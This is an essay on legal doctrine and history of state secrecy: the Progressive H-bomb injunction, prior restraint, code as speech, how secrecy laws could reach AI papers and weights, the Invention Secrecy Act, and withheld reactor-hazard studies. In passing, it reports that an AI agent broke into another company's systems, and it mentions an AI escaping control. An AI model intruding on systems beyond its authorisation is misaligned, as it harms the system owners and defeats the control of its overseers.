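Howard Morland, the article's author, was a freelance journalist and anti-nuclear campaigner. He had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had never held a security clearance. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that at first he only wanted a diagram and a model of the bomb for his lectures, with each part carrying the logo of the company that made it.

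Morland began with encyclopedia articles, including two by members of the original design team, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe. Their explanations conflicted, and he spent months working out what was missing. With the Department of Energy's permission, he toured weapons plants and interviewed staff, usually telling them who he was and why he was asking. Someone may have leaked him a secret, by accident or on purpose. When a congressman sent the department a list of Morland's questions about plutonium production, officials classified the questions.

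Morland and his editors believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that only controls on nuclear materials could stop the weapons from spreading. They were also "willing to provoke a test case".

A draft reached George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who for years had challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb. None had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors dismissed his advice, sent the draft to the department. On February 27 the magazine sent its own copy and asked officials to check it for accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued on March 8.

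### A secret made of public facts

In *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) called the government's theory "unique" because it required neither a leak nor a decision to classify. He had been *The New York Times*'s lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier.

The magazine replied that everything in the article was already public. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive its contents from Teller's encyclopedia entry. The government accepted that some of the facts were public but argued that Morland had put certain concepts together for the first time. Its most persuasive witness was Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored Bethe's own article on the bomb in 1950.

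Public facts can add up to a secret that is hard to work out. Rathjens's students had the same library as Morland and failed to do it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) noted that Morland had to recognise which information mattered and make the right guesses. He also cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. AI models can now do this kind of sifting easily, so the government would have more reason to treat compiled public facts as secret today, but it would find that secrecy harder to enforce.

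### Warren's injunction

Judge Robert Warren blocked the article temporarily on March 9, remarking that he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. At the full hearing on March 26, he relied on written statements and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts. The magazine's lawyers had obtained clearances to see the secret evidence, but they could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors had refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements that prevented them from publishing.

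Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with a large and sophisticated industry could build the bomb. Only five countries had one 26 years after the first American test. He accepted that others might get it eventually, but considered the delay valuable in itself.

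He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. When the two sides did not agree on the mediation he offered, he issued what he believed was the first injunction of its kind in American history.

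Supporters of AI secrecy often reason in the same way. Their argument is serious, but it compares only how bad the two outcomes would be, not how likely they are. If the feared harm is terrible enough, a judge could suppress almost anything because of a small chance that it would contribute to that harm. Warren found only that the article "could" speed up another country's programme. He still concluded that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, although the government had not claimed that the danger was immediate.

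### How the case collapsed

The government gave away information by bringing the lawsuit. In April, a group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

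Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two reports with detailed information on weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused in June, saying officials had declassified the reports by mistake. The opinion explaining this was classified, and MTSU notes that the defendants could not get permission to read it.

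The final leak came from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, and the first person whose design the government classified would win. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had deduced from public sources. The government obtained a court order barring a student newspaper at Berkeley from publishing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on September 16. The government then dropped its cases, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue.

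Morland later pointed out that the number of acknowledged hydrogen-bomb powers had stayed at five. India and North Korea have both claimed successful hydrogen-bomb tests since 1979, but experts dispute whether any new country has built such a weapon. No public evidence connects either programme to the article. The predicted harm has not visibly followed, although Warren could not have known that in March 1979.

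### Why no higher court settled the doctrine

The magazine had appealed, but federal courts decide only live disputes, and by October there was nothing left to suppress. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) contains only the case details and the word "DISMISSED".

Warren's decision is therefore the view of a single trial judge, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow. It also granted only a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show only that it would probably win the case. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the doctrine and left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the episode.

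No similar case has followed. Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors avoid trials over leaks because they may have to reveal more secrets in court, and that they tend to use the Espionage Act when they do charge someone over nuclear information. The government also has little reason to risk a ruling against a doctrine that already deters most people.

### The test for a prior restraint

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is the leading early case on the presumption against prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication. The Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close scandal-mongering newspapers, but the majority allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

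Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its brief joint opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden, and each justice also wrote separately. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which one colleague joined. Stewart asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

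On a natural reading, a serious risk does not meet this standard, and neither does harm that depends on a long series of later decisions by other people. Classification does not meet it either, since the Pentagon Papers were classified.

Warren distinguished the hydrogen-bomb article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and from which he thought the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The most important difference to him was that Congress had specifically forbidden the disclosure of Restricted Data, whereas no comparable statute had supported the government in 1971. A statute strengthens the government's case because it shows that Congress as well as the president considers the information dangerous, but Congress cannot lower a constitutional standard by passing a law.

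The standard applies only to stopping a publication in advance. Two of the justices who voted for the newspapers in 1971 suggested that the government might still prosecute them after publication.

### Bernstein and Junger

Researchers often share a method as both a paper and a program. In the 1990s, courts first considered whether programs count as speech, at a time when American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon.

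Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. The government told him he needed a licence. A district judge in California ruled for him, and in 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

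Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling binds federal judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the court added that judges should consider what a program can do, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

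The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher find that lower courts since *Bernstein* have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld a ban on posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, although it accepted that code is partly expression. Another judge declined to block federal restrictions on online files for 3D-printed guns.

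### Papers, weights and outputs

Mark and Scher argue that research papers have the strongest claim to protection because courts have long defended academic freedom. Company papers are probably protected too, although a court might treat them as a lesser kind of speech. Algorithms have nearly as strong a claim, since engineers write them as readable text and discuss them with one another.

Model weights are different because people do not normally use them to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and cite the *Bernstein* panel as having denied object code protection, but the panel left that question open. The comparison is still sensible, though the later cases on software's function support it better than *Bernstein* does. A company could reply that it publishes weights so other scientists can study them, which is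 closer to sharing data than to selling a machine.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model as that person's own speech, even if the model strays from what the person intended. Readers also have a right to receive it. The model would have no speech rights. On this view, even instructions for a biological weapon are speech, so a rule that made companies filter them would probably have to serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. They think such a rule could meet that standard.

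#### Why classification would face the harder test

A law that classified AI research would forbid people to publish particular ideas because of their content. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to treat its enforcement as a "classic" prior restraint and apply Stewart's standard. As in 1971, the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a paper's publication, and labelling the paper secret would not be enough.

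The government would also need hard evidence. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known in 1979, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction from AI. The government now has more to show a judge, because AI models have found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on, and an OpenAI agent has broken into another company's systems. It would still have to connect the particular paper to abilities like these.

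Licensing the release of models is easier to defend. Courts call this an administrative prior restraint and can uphold it if the rules set clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Even these safeguards would be unnecessary if a judge decided that the rules did not depend on the content of speech.

The review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 avoids this test as long as it is truly voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory in its present form, it could easily fail the test, because the threshold appears to be secret and companies cannot challenge a decision in court.

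### Secrecy by contract or clearance

Courts are much more willing to enforce a promise of secrecy. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing to the agency before publication, because he had signed a secrecy agreement. The agency could remove only classified information that the government had not officially disclosed.

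The Supreme Court went further in 1980. Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, as his agreement with the agency required. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still made him hand over his profits because he had broken the agreement. The reasoning is that officers like Snepp freely accept the restriction in return for access to secrets, whereas Morland had signed no agreement and received no such access.

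The clearance rules that the NSA is considering for cryptography could therefore give the government powers over AI researchers that it would struggle to get otherwise. Depending on the wording, a researcher who signed an agreement to see one government secret might have to submit later papers on the same subject for review, while a university cryptographer who had signed nothing could publish the same result.

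This assumes that the researcher or company agreed freely. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies to stop supporting a speaker, but may not coerce them with threats. An AI company could argue that a request to withhold research was unlawful if officials had backed it with a threat of export controls. But the company would have to prove the threat and be willing to sue a government that can delay its next product.

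Employers can impose secrecy more easily than the government can, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. A researcher who wants to publish against a company's wishes usually has no constitutional argument against the company.

### A method that speeds up AI research

Suppose a researcher wants to publish the training recipe that doubled a company's research speed in the earlier example. The company agrees, and neither has signed a secrecy agreement with the government. Congress has passed a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that makes such methods secret. Officials hear about the paper a week before it appears and ask a judge to block its publication.

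The paper is speech because it explains an idea to other people, and an order blocking its publication would be a prior restraint. The statute helps the government, as it did in the Progressive case in 1979, but the outcome depends on the harm publication would cause.

The government's best argument is that knowledge about AI can be put to use faster than knowledge about nuclear weapons. A country that read Morland's article still needed years of industrial work, while a rival with large data centres could start using the recipe the same week. The damage would be irreparable because nobody could withdraw the paper once it was published. The government could show the judge secret test results in which models built with the recipe broke into well-defended networks. It could also use Warren's point about public debate, since voters can discuss a doubling of research speed without knowing how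 to reproduce it.

The company would answer that the recipe does no damage by itself. Someone must use it to train a model, the model must turn out to be dangerous, and someone must misuse it or lose control of it. Each step takes time and gives governments and companies a chance to intervene. Losing a lead over foreign competitors matters, but it is hard to call it direct and immediate damage to the nation. The company could add that rivals might find the recipe anyway, and that hospitals, universities and safety researchers would benefit from it.

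Under Stewart's standard the company should win, unless the secret tests link this particular recipe to a specific and imminent danger. A judge who reasoned as Warren did could easily rule the other way, because a superintelligent system that escapes control is at least as frightening as a hydrogen bomb, and the disparity-of-risk argument requires little proof that this will happen.

The government might get much of what it wanted even if it eventually lost in court. The order against *The Progressive* lasted about six months, and in that time a company using the recipe could do research that used to take it a year. But the government could act in 1979 only because it had the draft before publication. If the researcher posted the paper online without warning, officials could only prosecute. A public lawsuit would also reveal to every rival that the recipe worked, just as the government's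 statements had confirmed Morland's design.

### Questions the courts have left open

On appeal in 1979, the government argued more broadly that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. The case ended before the court ruled on this. If a court accepted that argument, most AI papers would lose the protection that Mark and Scher expect them to have.

It is also unclear how far Congress could punish publication instead of preventing it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an aid group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to listed terrorist organisations. The Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licensing for AI models, because it suggests that courts will accept some speculative future harms as a justification. Government lawyers would probably also cite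 it to defend an AI secrecy law. But the aid group planned to work directly with the terrorist organisations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak about them independently. A scientific paper written for the public looks more like independent speech.

Finally, nobody knows what a prosecutor would have to prove about the researcher's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson observe that once Warren had decided the article was dangerous, he seemed to assume that the magazine had "reason to believe" it would cause harm, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. If other judges did the same under an AI statute, researchers could face prison for misjudging what a rival might do with their work, even if they had published it to make AI safer.

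## The Invention Secrecy Act and orders that silence inventors

The government needed a court order to stop *The Progressive*, but it can silence a patent applicant without going to court. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issues secrecy orders that forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, and it withholds their patents. An order can cover an invention that a private person made with private money.

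To get a patent, an inventor normally has to disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and in return gets a temporary monopoly. Foreign governments can read these descriptions too. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Congress first authorised secrecy orders near the end of the First World War and revived them in 1940. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a 2026 law review article, that a coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and exposed the inventions. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951 to keep the system going in peacetime.

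### From filing to release

Patent Office staff screen new applications for anything that might affect national security. Only 25 of the nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, and they spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The figures come from the examiners' union, which had a reason to make the work sound minor because President Trump had barred patent staff from the union on national security grounds. The White House called the secrecy review essential in a fact sheet quoted in IPWatchdog's *Trump Order Bars USPTO Patents Employees from POPA Membership* (2025).

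Applicants cannot see the list of sensitive technologies that the screeners use. When the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reviewed the system in 2018, the government had not released the criteria then in use. The most recent list with its details intact dates from 1971 and included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Britain released a similar list from 2008 with few redactions, so Nestor doubts that the American one needs so many.

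If a patent application looks sensitive, the Patent Office shows it to defence agencies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an agency can ask for a secrecy order if it concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security". If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that publication "might" be. The Patent Office must issue the order if an agency asks for it.

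USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest mainly prevents illegal exports and lets the applicant use the technology in business and file patent applications in certain friendly countries. Another requires the applicant to handle the invention like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases, including most requests from outside the Defense Department.

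Examiners keep working on the application until it is ready for approval, and then stop. The secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly by confirming that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime it lasts until a year after the fighting ends. An applicant can petition to have the order lifted, but the Patent Office sends the petition to a defence agency to decide. The applicant can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects about five such petitions a year, plus twenty asking for changes to the order or for permission to tell someone about the invention.

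Anyone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*. The inventor can also lose the patent application and any claim to compensation.

An inventor can claim compensation once the Patent Office confirms that it would otherwise have approved the patent. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Inventors find it hard to prove how much they would have earned from a product they were never allowed to sell. In 1980 a House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", according to Nestor. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* reports that Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the next year.

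Inventors could avoid a secrecy order by applying for a patent in another country first, so the law requires a licence to do that. The requirement applies to any invention made in the United States, whatever the inventor's nationality. An application to the USPTO counts as a request for a licence, and people who want to file abroad first can petition for one separately. The office expects almost 7,000 such petitions a year. Deliberately filing abroad without a licence carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order.

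### How many orders there are

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures. The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors working without government funding.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
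| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Over these five years officials issued 674 orders and lifted 81. Even in 2024 they lifted less than 1% of the orders in force, so yearly renewal looks nearly automatic. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the extra orders in 2024. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors for fiscal year 2025.

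Secrecy orders are still rare. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, testified that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. Based on those totals, the rate of new orders was about one per 1,300 applications in 2024 and, for private inventors, about one per 26,000 in 2025.

### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

The best-known orders on civilians concerned encryption. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device. Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, and three partners applied for one on the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. In April 1978 both applications received secrecy orders requested by the NSA.

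The Act forbids an inventor to reveal the invention, but on its face it does not forbid complaining about the order. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later treated that order as a mistake, because the ideas were already in the open literature. Nicolai and his partners went to the press about the Phasorphone order, and the government withdrew it in October, after about six months. Publicity probably did more to end that order than the formal right of appeal.

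Nestor quotes the NSA's director as saying in 1979 that if an inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Oddly for a security law, this meant that if two people knew the same dangerous thing, the government could silence only the one who wanted a patent. The dispute helped lead the NSA to seek voluntary review of cryptography papers instead.

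### What secrecy did to later inventions

The best evidence on the economic cost of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when officials issued about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one patent application in 25 and inventions from radar to synthetic materials. On November 30, 1945, they cancelled nearly all the orders still in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study what happened to the inventions and the companies behind them. He combined wartime agency records, which identified about three-quarters of the secret applications, with data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the atomic bomb patents because they stayed secret after the war.

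Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. The effects were weaker for large companies and strongest for companies outside the government's wartime research programme, which probably had no government buyer for inventions they couldn't sell elsewhere.

Gross also found that among these outside companies, patents kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) cites a figure from an earlier version of his work: secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. Most of the orders ended at about the same time, so the 1940 inventions had generally been secret for years and the 1945 ones for months. The 1945 inventions may also have differed in other ways,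 but the gap fits Gross's conclusion that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions.

His evidence also supports the secrecy programme. New technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. This shows that the orders kept ideas out of print, but it can't show whether spies obtained them.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, used statistical matching to compare inventions under Invention Secrecy Act orders with similar ones that the public could read. They measured follow-on work by patent citations and by the similarity of later patents' wording. The secret inventions had much less follow-on work, and the gap persisted after officials lifted the orders. The researchers call the result a "lost generation of inventions". Matching cannot remove every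 difference between the two groups, because officials choose inventions for their military value and civilian companies may have less reason to build on those. But two different methods, applied to different periods, gave results in the same direction.

These harms would grow if officials used the Act more widely. FAS's *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* reported that in 2012 the Patent Office, at the direction of Congress, considered extending secrecy orders to inventions that matter to "economic security". Business groups and patent lawyers replied that companies would lose technical information and do less research, or stop applying for patents. In 1945, officials discussing a peacetime secrecy programme had also worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

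### Nestor's case against the orders, and the best defence

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors are partly obsolete and may be unconstitutional. The first claim rests on a law that in 2013 changed the American patent system to favour whoever files first. Inventors can now publish their work anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year. Publishing early can help them, because it stops a rival's later disclosure from blocking the patent. Once an invention is public, officials have little reason to order secrecy.

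This gap is real, but many valuable inventions will not be disclosed through it, because China and some European countries have much stricter grace periods. A company that wants patents there has to keep its invention secret until it files. Nestor accepts this, but thinks a safeguard that depends on inventors behaving ideally is not a good one.

Her constitutional argument is stronger. A secrecy order is a prior restraint on information the inventor created, and an official imposes it without first meeting the strict test courts apply to such restraints. She thinks the Act as a whole may survive because some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the test, but an individual inventor could have a good case.

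Inventors have difficulty getting a court to hear a First Amendment challenge to a secrecy order. The Damnjanovics brought one, but the judge dismissed the claim because the Air Force had already lifted their order. An inventor who sues while an order is in force may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court by asserting that disclosure would harm national security. Nestor found only two relevant cases that raised a free speech claim. She wants judges to hear challenges in private while an order is in force, and inventors to keep the right to sue afterwards. Both changes would keep the invention secret for as long as a court thought necessary.

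The best defence of the system begins with the fact that nobody has to apply for a patent. An applicant asks the government for a monopoly, and it seems reasonable for the government to refuse to publish a weapon design in return. Most orders cover inventions that the government made or funded. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type. The law at least promises compensation, which the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules do not automatically give a private scientist.

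This is a better reason to withhold publication than to silence the inventor. Unlike Snepp, the former CIA officer, a private inventor receives no government secrets in return for silence and often gets no warning. The order covers the invention itself, so withdrawing the application probably would not restore the inventor's freedom to speak.

### Which AI inventions the Act could catch

The Act applies most easily to AI inventions that companies have good reasons to patent. A rival can buy a chip and take it apart, so chip designers usually want legal protection. Defence contractors also patent software that picks out targets, steers drones or interprets radar signals. These inventions resemble the ones that already receive secrecy orders, and the government often paid for them.

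The Act would not cover most of what AI companies keep secret. The company in the earlier example, whose recipe doubled its research speed, would do better to keep the recipe as a trade secret than to patent it, and then the Act would give officials no power over it. The Patent Office normally publishes an application after 18 months, so applying for a patent would eventually show every competitor how the recipe worked. The company would also struggle to prove that a rival was using the recipe inside a private data centre. The Act would not reach model weights, safety test results or measurements of research speed either, because companies don't normally patent them. The cryptographic research that companies paused in 2026 is also mostly outside the Act, since abstract mathematics cannot be patented.

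AI companies patent some general methods. Google applied for a patent on the transformer in 2017, shortly before its researchers published their paper. Officials screen even provisional applications, so in principle they could have ordered secrecy. But machine learning researchers often publish around the time they file, which leaves defence agencies very little time to act.

If a company did apply for a patent on its training recipe and an agency caught the application in time, a secrecy order might harm the company less than it would harm a manufacturer. Depending on the order's terms, the company could keep using the recipe on its own servers and selling access to the resulting model, because customers would never see the method. It would lose the patent and might have to keep the recipe from its foreign staff, and outsiders would not see the description in the patent.

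Automating more AI research could put more inventions beyond the Act's reach. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. A person who closely guides an AI system can still qualify, but if the system makes the whole invention, no one can validly patent it, so a company has little reason to file an application.

No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the government does not publish the subjects of current orders, and a company that received one might prefer not to mention it. More than 6,500 orders are in force, many of them for the armed forces, and some probably cover machine learning in weapons or sensors. The NSA requested two orders in fiscal year 2024, after requesting none in the previous four years, but the official figures do not show what those orders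 covered.

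## How official secrecy about reactor hazards affected safety

The Invention Secrecy Act mostly keeps useful inventions from the public, but governments have also withheld knowledge of dangers. The best-documented examples involve nuclear reactors. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, American, British and Soviet officials knew about hazards that they did not fully explain to the public, to outside scientists or, in the Soviet case, to the engineers operating the reactors.

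Most of this secrecy came from officials choosing not to publish, rather than from formal classification. The main American documents concerned civilian power stations and contained no weapon secrets, so officials could have released them. This kind of secrecy can be harder to fight than classification, because outsiders cannot ask for a draft they have never heard of. Much AI secrecy in 2026 works the same way, as when officials told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models.

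### The accident study that the Atomic Energy Commission withheld

Congress had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1957 the commission published WASH-740, a study by its Brookhaven laboratory of the worst accident a large reactor might have. Congress was deciding how to insure the new industry and needed to know how big the claims could be. The study assumed that the reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, points out that "large" then meant only 100 to 200 megawatts.

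In the Brookhaven study's worst case, an accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The commission had polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and put it at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the casualty figures for years, and Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the commission in the 1970s, called the study an "albatross around our necks".

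In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission for Congress, asked for an update. The results were worse than in 1957 because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. Brookhaven estimated up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

The commission never issued the revision. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee that an accident could do substantially more damage than the 1957 study had estimated, but he gave no figures. The commission released the working papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

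It is hard to show that the secrecy made any reactor more dangerous. The revision had not uncovered a new fault, and any nuclear engineer could have guessed that a bigger reactor would release more radiation. The secrecy did the most harm to the people deciding where to put the plants and who should pay for an accident. At public hearings on the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, a conservation group wanted to ask how officials would warn and evacuate people living nearby but, according to a complaint sent to the Joint Committee, was not allowed to. Refusing the group would have been harder if the new estimates had been public.

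### The emergency-cooling hearings

Larger reactors also depended more heavily on emergency cooling. If a main pipe breaks, a reactor loses the water that carries heat away from its fuel, and the fuel can melt even after the chain reaction has stopped. The emergency system is meant to flood the core with fresh water before that happens. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pushed most of the emergency water out of the model before it reached the simulated core.

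The commission issued interim safety rules in June 1971 and opened hearings on them the following January. The hearings continued into 1973 and took about 125 days. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, did much of the questioning. Its representatives, the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, obtained internal memos and cross-examined the commission's experts. Several specialists from the government's laboratories testified that they doubted the computer models behind the rules.

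These doubts were not classified, but they had stayed inside the organisation partly because the division that paid for safety research was also developing new reactors. Researchers therefore had to report bad news to an office that did not want to hear it. The hearings let outsiders question those researchers under oath, which publication alone would not have done.

In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules. Among other changes, it lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted. The critics were right that the commission had been too confident, but the hazard was probably smaller than they had feared.

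Congress broke up the commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. One reason for the split was the conflict of interest that the hearings exposed. Another was the oil crisis, which made politicians want a single agency for all kinds of energy research.

### The Windscale fire and the Penney report

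On October 10, 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. It was one of two air-cooled reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for British bombs. Neutrons make energy build up in a reactor's graphite, and staff periodically released it by heating the core. This time they heated it twice, and the fuel caught fire. Sun quotes a worker who told the inquiry that they had reheated the pile several times before without serious harm. The authorities had to destroy milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn, 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*).

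The damage could have been much worse without filters on the chimneys. Years earlier, a scientist named Price at the Harwell research laboratory had calculated what would happen if a pile burned and its cooling air carried radioactivity up an unfiltered chimney. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that he took his fears to his superiors, including the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft. Cockcroft became convinced that the piles needed filters, but the chimneys were already well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. Colleagues in the engineering office called them "Cockcroft's follies", but in 1957 they caught a good deal of the radioactivity. Insiders in a secret weapons programme had identified the hazard and reduced it without public pressure, because someone senior took the warning seriously.

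The Atomic Energy Authority ran Windscale and chose the people who investigated the fire. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, names the chairman as Sir William Penney, who led the British bomb programme. The other members were the deputy director of Harwell and two professors from the Authority's own panel of consultants. An MP had asked Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, to consider an independent committee. Penney's group interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

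The report was remarkably frank for an inquiry by insiders. It criticised the instruments, the staff's decisions and the way the Authority had organised the work. Macmillan admired its honesty in his diary. But he had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to let the United States share nuclear information with Britain again, and he feared that the report would lead Congress to refuse.

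On November 8 Macmillan told Parliament that the report had been written to help the Authority manage Windscale (Hansard, 1957). He said he wanted to give the country the fullest possible information, and published a White Paper with a "less technical version" of the findings. The public learned the immediate cause of the fire and that the Authority's organisation had been weak. The full report stayed closed until January 1988, when the archives released it with other thirty-year-old government papers.

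Withholding the report probably did little direct harm to safety. The Authority's engineers had the full text, and they never restarted either pile. A 1959 law created an inspectorate for commercial reactors but exempted the Authority's own. The public lost the chance to judge the organisation that was about to build many more reactors, and to compare Macmillan's summary with the original. Macmillan withheld the report partly because he was concerned about embarrassment in front of an ally, which would not justify classification under today's American rules.

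### The shutdown flaw in the Soviet RBMK

At Chernobyl, poor communication about a known hazard probably contributed to a disaster. The reactor that exploded on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a large Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an IAEA report also known as INSAG-7, explains how the reactor's emergency shutdown system could briefly increase the reaction it was supposed to stop.

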